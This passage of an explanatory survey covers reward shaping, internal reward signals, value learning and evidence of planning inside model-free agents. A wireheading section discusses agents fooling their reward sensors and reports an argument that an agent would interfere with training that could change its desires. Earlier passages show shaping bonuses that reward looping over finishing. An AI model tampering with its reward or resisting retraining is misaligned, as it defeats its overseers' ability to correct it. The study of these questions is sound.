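- When they continue from B, the first learner pays 2 and lowers its estimate from 0 to −1. The second receives nothing, finds that C looks worthless, and lowers its estimate from 2 to 1.

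The two estimates for continuing still differ by 2, which is Φ(B), and so do the two estimates for going back. Since the gap is the same for every action in a state, it can't affect which action looks best. Wiewiora's proof extends this step by step to any sequence of experiences. It covers every learner that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values, including those that take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. It also holds for Sarsa, the family of methods that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

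This kind of shaping reward gives the agent starting values, which experience then corrects. That is why a bad potential can greatly delay the final policy but can't make it worse. Wiewiora notes that when the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are too high, the time grows only polynomially if an action taken in a given state always has the same result, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated.

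If an agent stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values rather than changing the rewards. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entries to fill in, so a shaping reward is often more convenient.

### A trial on a running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids or simple balancing tasks, where it often speeds up learning a great deal. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a task closer to current robotics, training a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds with ten controlled leg joints and its arms held still. Their baseline rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky movement, high torque and crashes. They then added three common shaping terms, which favoured an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs.

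Jeon and colleagues added these terms directly in one group of runs, as a reward at every step for good posture. In a second group, they added the terms as potentials, so that only changes in posture counted. A third group used only the baseline rewards. They scored all ten runs in each group on the baseline rewards.

The three groups ended up performing about equally well, and potential-based shaping learned only slightly faster. But its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping. Heavily weighted direct rewards made the robot run worse in order to hold its posture. The reward for an upright body did the most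 harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

For example, with direct shaping the robot ran at an average body height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' guess of 0.6. With the same height term used as a potential, it settled at 0.639 metres and scored slightly better on the baseline rewards.

The result is a weaker test of the theorem than it appears, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the agent's own discount factor was 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, but found that it made training much more stable. This is likely because shaping with γ = 0.99 can penalize the agent for an improvement. For example, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 100.5 has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5. Over a whole episode these penalties cancel out, but before then they may mislead a learner with rough value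 estimates. Keeping the potentials close to 0 would reduce the problem without giving up the guarantee.

The learners also did not all reach the optimum. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping fixed both problems. If every run had found the best policy for its rewards, potential-based shaping could have made almost no difference to the gait.

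Even so, most successful robots have learned from direct shaping. Robot software usually computes rewards from the current state or action alone, while a difference of potentials needs two successive states. Discounting also causes the instability just described. Behboudian and colleagues point out that people may find it difficult or impossible to translate advice about actions, such as "move right or down", into a potential. Sometimes the designer also wants a particular posture for its own sake. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under the task reward, so a robot that must run upright, for example because it is carrying a tray, needs a direct reward for doing so. That reward becomes part of the goal, and its weight matters as much as that of any other part.

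### Potentials that change during training

A designer who can't supply good potentials can let the agent learn them. In *APF+* (2025), a video game agent learns its potential from the data it collects during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses a changing value function as the potential, following Ng and colleagues' suggestion that the potential approximate V\*.

Sources disagree on whether the theorem still holds when potentials change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko showing that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes potentials for training language models, favors a fixed potential and warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy.

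The telescoping sum explains when each is right. Suppose the agent enters B while its potential is 2 and receives 1.8. Before the agent leaves, an update lowers B's potential to 1. If the reward for leaving subtracts the potential on arrival, 2, the discounted rewards around the loop still add up to 0. If it subtracts the new potential, 1, the agent gains 0.9 from every such loop. Devlin and Kudenko's version subtracts the potential on arrival, so a program that uses it has to store that number instead of recomputing it.

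Potentials that depend on actions as well as states can change which policy is best. A method called dynamic potential-based advice learns these potentials from arbitrary advice, and its inventors claimed that it preserved the best policy if all potentials started at 0. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it doesn't. When potentials depend on the action, the term left over from the start of the sum differs between actions, and it stops being 0 once learning has begun. They worked out a correction, but the corrected method no longer sped up learning, even when the advice was good. Their alternative leaves the rewards unchanged. It biases the agent's choices towards the advice at first and gradually reduces this bias to 0, which helped when the advice was good and did no lasting harm when it was bad.

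### Rewards written by language models

Writing shaping rewards is slow and takes expertise, so researchers now often ask a language model to do it. The model receives a description of the task and writes a reward function as code. A reinforcement learning agent trains on that function, and the model uses the results to revise it. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the attempts as a search tree so that the model can build on earlier versions, and reports better results than previous methods of this kind.

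Language models can write plausible reward terms that have little to do with success. In an example from *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), a robot has to lift a pot, and an unguided model may reward the speed of lifting at each instant. Trial and error may eventually remove such a term, but every trial requires a training run.

The generated rewards also lack the guarantee of the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this of its own rewards, which omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. It singles out bonuses given at every step, which can favour longer episodes or delay their end. In the snack problem, a bonus above 1 for each step that keeps the episode going makes shuttling better than finishing. A bonus given only the first time the agent reaches a milestone can't cause a loop, but it can still change the agent's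 choice. If finishing gave only 0.5, the agent ought to take the snack, but a one-time bonus of 2 for entering B would make it choose to work instead.

It is safer to have the model supply only the potential and let fixed code compute the difference. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential, and adapt both the theorem and Wiewiora's equivalence to their method. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, mentioned above, does the same with a model that can interpret images. It sets the potential of final states to 0 and keeps improving the other potentials during training. If the model misjudges how close the agent is to the goal, the mistake acts as a bad first guess, which can waste a lot of training but can't make the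 wrong behaviour the best one.

Jeon and colleagues observe that existing reward code can often be converted too, because any term that depends only on the state can serve as a potential.

### Checking a shaping term

The following checks apply to any extra reward, including process rewards for the steps of a language model's answer and approval from an overseer.

1. Try to write the term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If no potential fits, either use the term itself as Φ or treat it as part of the task and justify its weight.
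2. Confirm that the code uses the agent's own γ, and that Φ counts as 0 wherever an episode ends, time limits included. If potentials change during training, confirm that the agent pays the potential it was credited with on arrival.
3. Script several episodes from the same start, including one that loops for a long time, and add up the discounted shaping rewards alone. The totals should all be close to −Φ(s₀). In the snack problem, the bonus of 2 fails immediately, with totals of 0 for the snack, 2 for finishing and 10.53 for shuttling.
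4. Build a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, and compare the best policies with and without the term.
5. Train with the term at a tenth of its weight, at full weight and at ten times its weight, and score every run on the task's own reward. If the score drops sharply as the weight rises, look at what the agent is doing to earn the extra reward.

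## Building in pleasure-like internal signals

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which suits an agent that can eventually find that policy. Some agents never will, however long they train, because they observe too little or look too few steps ahead. A designer may get better results from these agents by giving them an internal reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. The agent learns from the internal reward or uses it to choose actions, while the designer still judges its behaviour by the original measure.

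Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the problem of finding the best internal reward, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. In symbols, the designer looks for

r\* = the reward function r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is everything that happens to the agent over its lifetime while it learns from r, and F(h) is the designer's score for that lifetime. E averages over the environments the agent might face. The designer can search for the best r by running the agent through many simulated lifetimes with each candidate and keeping the one with the highest average score. The designer's own measure is normally one of the candidates, so the best internal reward can't do worse than that measure, apart from errors in the search.

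The model for this is evolution, where F is reproductive success and r is whatever an animal finds rewarding. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the urge to explore, as it did the taste for food. Psychologists once thought that animals learn to value exploring because it leads to food, but children explore very soon after birth, and the urge doesn't fade when exploring stops leading to food. In Singh and colleagues' view, curiosity and hunger differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

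### A bird that does better with the wrong goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. There is only one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird knows only where it is, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm in its own square. It can't remember which corridors it has just checked. It learns a world model from experience and uses it to plan far ahead.

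The designer's measure is the number of worms eaten, so the true reward is 1 per worm. The internal reward was a weighted sum of two parts, one for having just eaten and one for variety:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here, c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bird gets no variety bonus for repeating an action immediately, but it gets 0.89 for an action it last took ten steps ago, about six times the reward for a worm. Sorg and colleagues found the two weights by testing candidate pairs and scoring each pair by the number of worms the bird ate.

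| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Planner with the true reward | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Same planner with the best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Planner that also tracks which spots it has checked | 115.3 |

With the true reward, the bird averaged fewer than two worms per 200,000-step run. It probably kept returning to the corridor where it first found food. In its model, that corridor still had some chance of holding a worm and the others had none, but the next worm was always somewhere else and stayed there until the bird ate it. The variety bonus made the bird visit all the corridors, so it found a worm about every 13 steps, even though its world model predicted the worms' locations no better.

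In another experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Eight steps were enough to reach food from any square, and at that depth the true reward produced the best possible behaviour. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

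Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from an internal reward. If so, the right reward depends on the agent's limits. Engineers who gave the bird a memory of recent visits would have to repeat the search for a reward, because one that mostly favors variety might then make the bird perform worse. The search also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate must be tested over whole simulated lifetimes, and a reward tuned in a poor simulator may fail in the real environment.

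### Wanting and enjoying

Economists have a similar argument about people. In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2010) distinguish decision utility, the satisfaction that guides a choice beforehand, from experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows. For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are about as happy as everyone else. They argue that evolution let the two utilities differ because of two limits of the brain. Satisfaction can only be so strong or so weak, and people can't reliably tell apart two options that promise nearly the same amount.

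Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and a person can't notice differences below 0.01. If this scale has to cover outcomes worth anything from 0 to 1,000, the person may confuse options that differ by less than 10 in value. Now suppose an early choice, such as where to live, narrows the remaining outcomes to between 400 and 420. Stretching the whole scale over that range makes differences as small as 0.2 noticeable, so later choices improve.

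People who knew that the scale would reset after a move would have less reason to choose the better place. In Robson and Samuelson's model, people therefore evolve to ignore the reset when they choose, and they expect more satisfaction from a good move than they later feel. In the simplest version, with errors of perception close to zero, a person who chooses well ends up satisfied half the time, depending on luck after the move, no matter how well the move itself turned out.

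Without the two limits, evolution could make satisfaction rise with fitness, just as Sorg and colleagues' unlimited planner needs only the true reward. The argument applies less directly to software, which can store numbers over a huge range and compare them exactly. It becomes relevant when value estimates are noisy, because the agent may then misjudge which of two actions with similar values is better.

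### Reward, prediction error and mood

Researchers who build "pleasure" into agents use the word for at least three different signals. The bird's variety bonus is a reward, and the bird plans to collect more of it.

A prediction error (the temporal-difference error from the section on horizons) measures whether things went better or worse than the agent expected. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) give the standard formula, which in words is

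prediction error = reward + γ × new prediction − old prediction

In the snack problem, an agent in C that expects 10 and receives 10 has an error of 0. If it had expected 12, the error would be −2, even though 10 is the largest reward available. Mirolli and colleagues used this kind of error to train a simulated robot, counting both ordinary rewards and unexpected events as reinforcement. In the more complex conditions, only the version that used both kinds of reinforcement performed well.

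A mood is a temporary state that changes how the agent decides, and the agent need not seek it or learn from it. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, built one into a small humanoid robot at the University of Hertfordshire. The robot had to keep up its simulated energy and hydration by visiting red balls for food and green balls for drink. Each need grew steadily, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. The strength of each motivation was

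motivation = need + need × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α sets how strongly this cue attracts the robot. A simulated pleasure hormone controlled α. Each bite released a burst of the hormone, which raised α from 0.1 to about 0.26, and the increase then halved every 3.3 seconds.

Suppose the robot is eating, with a hunger of 40, a thirst of 45, a food cue of 1 and no drink in view. With α at 0.1, hunger scores 44, which is below thirst, so the robot leaves to look for drink. Just after a bite, the hormone raises hunger's score to 50.4 and the robot keeps eating. The hormone makes the robot persist with a meal without making it more easily distracted by food at other times, whereas raising a fixed α would do both.

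Survival results were mixed. In an arena with food and drink in separate areas, five of ten robots with the hormone died within six minutes. With α fixed, nine died at 0.1, two at 0.35 and four at 0.6. A well-chosen constant did better than the hormone in this test, although Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone's settings.

In another test, drink was scarce, and some robots received an extra burst of hormone when they drank, regardless of how much drinking reduced their thirst. One of ten died, compared with four of ten without the extra burst. When the extra burst came from eating the plentiful food instead, three died. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Average discomfort, measured from the two needs, fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with the burst for drinking and to 52.2 with the burst for eating. Lewis and Cañamero warn that when pleasure is separated from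 need, a robot may encounter something very pleasurable that does it little good.

Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, used mood to control how much an agent thinks. Their agent, developed at Leiden University, moved through small mazes with food, lava and roadblocks. Before each move it could simulate one step ahead, either for every outcome it considered possible or only for the most promising. Its pleasure compared recent rewards with what it was used to:

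pleasure = (recent average − long-run average + fσ) / (2fσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of rewards over the long run, and f sets how sensitive the mood is. Pleasure stays between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when recent rewards match the long-run average. If the long-run average is 0.1, σ is 0.2 and f is 1, a recent average of 0.2 gives a pleasure of 0.75. As pleasure rose, the agent simulated fewer possibilities.

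Halfway through each run, Broekens and Verbeek switched the agent to a maze where it had to cross a roadblock, which carried a small penalty, to reach food. Pleasure dropped sharply, the agent simulated more, and pleasure recovered as it learned the new route. Averaged over many settings, the agent performed about as well as one that always simulated every possibility, using about a third as many simulated steps. However, the mazes were tiny and the agent looked only one step ahead. Another limitation is that an agent that has always done badly has a pleasure of about 0.5, so the signal doesn't prompt it to simulate more.

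### LeCun's proposal

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun designed a complete agent around an internal signal. The agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The designer fixes one part, the intrinsic cost, which represents basic drives such as avoiding damage and keeping enough energy, and learning can't alter it. The other part is a trained critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost the agent will incur later. The critic learns from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them, much as other agents learn values.

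The agent can either follow a reactive policy or plan. To plan, it proposes a sequence of actions, adds up the costs of the states its world model predicts, and adjusts the sequence to lower the total. It then carries out the first action or first few, and plans again. The reactive policy can learn to imitate the results, so that the agent can do familiar tasks without planning.

In the snack problem, the intrinsic cost is −1 for the snack and −10 for finishing. A planner that looks one step ahead from S assigns working a cost of 0, but a good critic predicts a cost of −9 from B. With γ = 0.9, working then has a cost of −8.1 and the snack −1, so the agent, which minimizes cost, works. The critic supplies the stored value that the short-sighted planner in the first section lacked.

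Researchers have built parts of this design. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts an abstract summary of the next camera image instead of every pixel. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to plan how to reach a goal shown in a photograph. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, and people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages.

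This is a working world model and planning mode, but the cost is only the difference between the predicted summary and the summary of the goal photograph, so the robot has no drives of its own, no critic and no reactive policy trained from its plans. No complete version of LeCun's agent appears to have been published by October 2026.

### Whether the agent will pursue the signal itself

An agent with an internal signal might find a way to raise the signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals worked for electrical stimulation of the brain. Whether an agent is likely to do this depends on whether it scores its plans by predicting the future reading of its signal, or by predicting the state of the world and judging that by what it values now.

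A robot might receive a reward of 1 for each cup a camera detects on a shelf. It has one cup to put away, but it could also tape a photograph of ten cups over the lens.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to use the photograph. They assume that the agent plans to maximise future reward and must learn from experience what produces it. Cups on the shelf and cups in the camera image explain its past rewards equally well. The agent can easily test which explanation is right by covering the lens, and it will find that the reward depends on the image.

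A stamp-collecting robot in a thought experiment is a counterexample to the idea that every agent must end up this way. The robot predicts how many stamps each action would put in its inventory and takes the action with the highest number. Onlookers reason that it can access only its own memory, not the real inventory, so it must be maximising the stamp counter stored there. But when someone offers it a choice between one stamp and a large increase in the counter, it takes the stamp. Its program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps, and has to predict how its actions would affect both. Because the thought experiment starts with a robot that already scores plans by predicted stamps, it shows that such a machine is possible, but not whether training on a reward signal would produce one.

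Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the agent need not represent reward, let alone want it. If a robot has been rewarded for putting cups away, training has strengthened the habits and aims that led it to do so. Knowing that the photograph would also produce reward gives the robot no reason to use it. This assumes that the robot doesn't score plans by predicted reward and hasn't already used the photograph by chance during training.

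In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers agents that plan with a world model. They can't apply the true reward function to imagined futures, so they score plans by learned desires. A separate process edits these desires whenever reward differs from what the agent expected, and gives credit to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Once "cup on the shelf" predicts the reward accurately, there is no error left to correct, so if the robot later learns that the camera image predicts the same reward, it doesn't start to desire the image. Byrnes compares this with a child who comes to want candy and later learns about the brain signals that candy causes.

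| Plans are scored by | The robot knows of the photograph but has never used it | It has covered the lens once by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward signal | Uses the photograph | Keeps using it |
| Predicted cups on the shelf, by a fixed rule | Puts the cup away | Puts the cup away |
| No explicit score, only trained habits and aims (Turner) | Puts the cup away | Drifts towards the photograph if training continues |
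| Learned desires (Byrnes) | Probably puts the cup away | Starts to find the photograph attractive, alongside cups |

Both Turner's and Byrnes's accounts are weakest in the third column, because an agent that explores widely enough will eventually cover the lens. Byrnes expects this to produce a weak drive for reward that competes with other desires, but leaves open whether a given agent will develop one. He also suspects that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas. If a robot's desires attached to the camera image from the start, it would want the photograph before ever trying it.

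In LeCun's design, the cost applies to the states that the world model predicts, so whether the agent could lower it by fooling its sensors depends on what those states represent. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* compares predicted summaries of camera images with a goal photograph. If its model could predict the effect of holding that photograph up to the lens, the planner would score this as a nearly perfect plan. A cost based on a reliable estimate of an object's position would not fall, but the critic could still learn to predict low costs for the trick if the agent's memory recorded low costs after tampering.

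Byrnes suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral, which would require much better tools for reading such models. Even an agent with no interest in its reward signal can be hard to correct. If it wants cups on shelves and understands that further training could change that desire, it has a reason to interfere with the training. Byrnes expects such interference by default, unless the agent also comes to want the process that edits its desires to continue.

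## Learning long-run value in advance

In the snack problem, the agent with stored values chose well because those values were already correct. An agent without a world model has to learn such values from its own runs, usually by temporal-difference learning. It can correct its estimates after every step, without waiting for the episode to end, because it uses its estimate for the new state in place of the reward still to come.

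### Q-learning on the snack problem

Q-learning, the method behind Wiewiora's two learners, applies this idea to the values of actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The agent took action a in state s, received the reward r and arrived in s′. The term "max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)" is its highest estimate for any action in s′. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of this error that each update corrects. When the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, the error averages zero and learning stops.

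The rule updates each estimate as if the agent will next choose the action with the highest estimated value, even if it actually tries something else. The agent can therefore learn the values of the best policy while it is still experimenting. If the estimates are stored in a table, they converge on the true values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually lowers α.

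Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the agent takes the working route again and again.

| After pass | Q(S, work) | Q(B, continue) | Q(C, finish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, working and continuing earn nothing and lead to states still valued at 0, so only the estimate for finishing rises, moving halfway from 0 to 10 and reaching 5. On the second pass, the agent in B finds that C is now worth 5, so its estimate for continuing moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, reaching 2.25. On the third, the estimate for working moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.03, reaching about 1.01. This is just above the snack's value of 1, so the agent chooses to work from then on.

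The reward's effect moves back one state per pass, so a reward 500 steps away would need at least 500 passes to affect the first choice. Multi-step returns, which Park and colleagues used for their simulated robots, reduce the number of passes. With three steps, the target for working on the first pass is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the estimate for working rises to 4.05. An agent that records the pass and applies the one-step rule in reverse order, from C back to S, also needs only one pass to raise that estimate to 1.01.

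The drawback of multi-step returns is that they include the agent's later mistakes. If the agent next works, goes back and takes the snack, the three-step return is only 0.81, and the estimate for working falls from 4.05 to 2.43, even though the mistake was going back. The one-step rule would instead have used the highest estimated value among the actions in B.

### Learning a policy with the help of values

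An agent can also adjust its policy directly. Policy-gradient methods give each action a probability and make actions more likely when good returns follow them. Actor-critic methods add learned values. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) write the update as

change in θ ∝ ( G − V(s) ) × ∇ log π(a | s)

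Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, G is the return after the action, and V(s) is the critic's estimate for the state. The last factor is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. The action becomes more likely if the return is higher than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is lower.

Subtracting V(s) matters because even a poor action can have a positive return. Suppose an agent in S is equally likely to work or take the snack, and it chooses the snack. With a common type of policy (softmax) and a step size of 0.5, the raw return of 1 would raise the snack's probability from 50% to 62%. S is worth 3.17 under coin-toss behaviour, so the corrected signal is 1 − 3.17 = −2.17, which lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. Over many steps, both signals change the policy in the same direction on average, but the corrected one is usually much less noisy.

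The expected size of this signal is the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the state's average under the current policy. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, point out that an agent can store advantages and so retrieve what a search would otherwise have to compute. If the critic is accurate, the agent can estimate an advantage after a single step:

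advantage ≈ r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Working in S leads to B, which is worth 5.93 under coin-toss behaviour, so the advantage of working is 0 + 0.9 × 5.93 − 3.17 = 2.17. The snack has the higher immediate reward (1 versus 0), but working has the higher advantage (2.17 versus −2.17). In B, where both rewards are 0, continuing has an advantage of about 3.1 and going back has one of about −3.1. The advantage is available immediately but reflects the long run, because V(s′) includes the rewards that tend to follow.

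Advantages shrink as the policy improves. Under the best policy, they equal the shaped rewards the agent received earlier when the potential was V\*, so the highest advantage in each state is 0.

An inaccurate critic produces inaccurate advantage estimates. If the critic starts with a value of 0 for every state, taking the snack has an apparent advantage of 1 and working has an apparent advantage of 0, so the actor at first learns to take the snack. It may almost stop choosing to work before the critic has learned the value of B. To prevent this, designers often reward the policy for staying somewhat random early in training.

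### A habit that holds no value

An agent can also come to favour an action simply because it has often taken it. *Habits without values* (2019) develops a model in which recently taken actions grow stronger whatever follows them. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version, in which every action starts with a strength of 0.5. After each choice, the chosen action's strength moves part of the way towards 1 and the others move towards 0.

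If such an agent takes the snack three times with a learning rate of 0.5, the snack's strength rises to 0.94 and working's falls to 0.06. If it works three times instead, the two values are swapped. The rule doesn't include the reward, so a habit can preserve a bad choice as easily as a good one.

If the reward for finishing fell to 0, an agent with stored values would lower its estimates over repeated passes and eventually switch to the snack, but the habit would only grow stronger. This difference is hard to see in the classic rat experiments because they withhold the food during testing. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that in both accounts, people respond without estimating outcomes or consulting their current goals. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to let the agent experience the new reward and see whether its choices change accordingly.

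### Chess without search at play time

Chess is a demanding test for learned values because almost every game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to play chess without simulating any future moves.

Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluated every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. It spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, which would take about 8,864 days on a single machine. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

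The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for its lower rating against programs: programs may take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes, people resign lost games while programs play on, and ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. They also compared several engines in a tournament and on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires a sequence of correct moves.

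| Player | Search at play time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for teaching | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned from games against themselves, using search during training. Adding search at play time raised each network's rating by more than 400 points. The comparison is rough, since the engines differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive. The transformer can't have memorised most of the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

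This experiment shows how much long-run value a network can store, but those values came from Stockfish's searches in advance, not from the transformer's own trial and error. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained in this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learned from. The rated games also involved some search. When the transformer's five best moves all appeared to be almost certain wins, the program checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice.

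Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to copy Stockfish's preferred move without learning any values. These networks solved 65.7% of a smaller puzzle set, compared with 83.3% for networks that learned the value of every move. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position provides one preferred move but about 30 move values.

Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) later designed the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that, without search, the networks similar in size to their own play better and use less computation.

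### Planning inside a model-free agent

A network that learned without a world model may still compute the consequences of its actions internally. Guez and colleagues looked for signs of this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their actor-critic agent's network repeated its internal computation several times before each move and kept the results for the next one.

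Guez and colleagues tested three abilities that planning should provide: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and using extra thinking time. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels. When an agent trained on only 10,000 levels moved to new ones, its success rate fell by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for a smaller version of the network. When agents trained with four boxes were given seven, their success rate fell by only 3.5%. Making trained agents wait up to ten steps before their first move raised their success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

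These results are consistent with planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce them too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, on an agent of the same design. One set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off each square and in which direction. A second set predicted the agent's own movements. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's future moves. The predicted routes also became more accurate when the agent had extra computing time.

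A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the apparent plan would change the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route.

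When they changed the agent's route, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Changing a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in at most 34%. The agent still solved the level in every case counted as a success, so the change redirected its plan rather than just disrupting its play.

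In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the agent from scratch and found that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within 70 million training steps. With more training, the benefit grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them record planned movements. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the memory of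 the 59 planning channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

The connections that extend a route encode where each push moves a box, so the agent has learned part of a world model even though its training didn't supply one. "Model-free" describes how an agent learned, so a designer can't assume the finished network never simulates anything.

The network's internal preferences also differ slightly from its reward. The reward includes a small penalty for each step, but the planning channels don't score routes by length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

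Sokoban suits this kind of planning because each move changes only nearby squares and the network has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

There is also partial evidence of lookahead in chess networks. Jenner and colleagues (2024) replaced a network's internal activity at single squares with activity from a different position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), this weakened the network's preference for the right move most when the square was the destination of a later move in the best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that a network also represents the opponent's moves, but couldn't determine whether the network uses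 this information.

### What stored values cost

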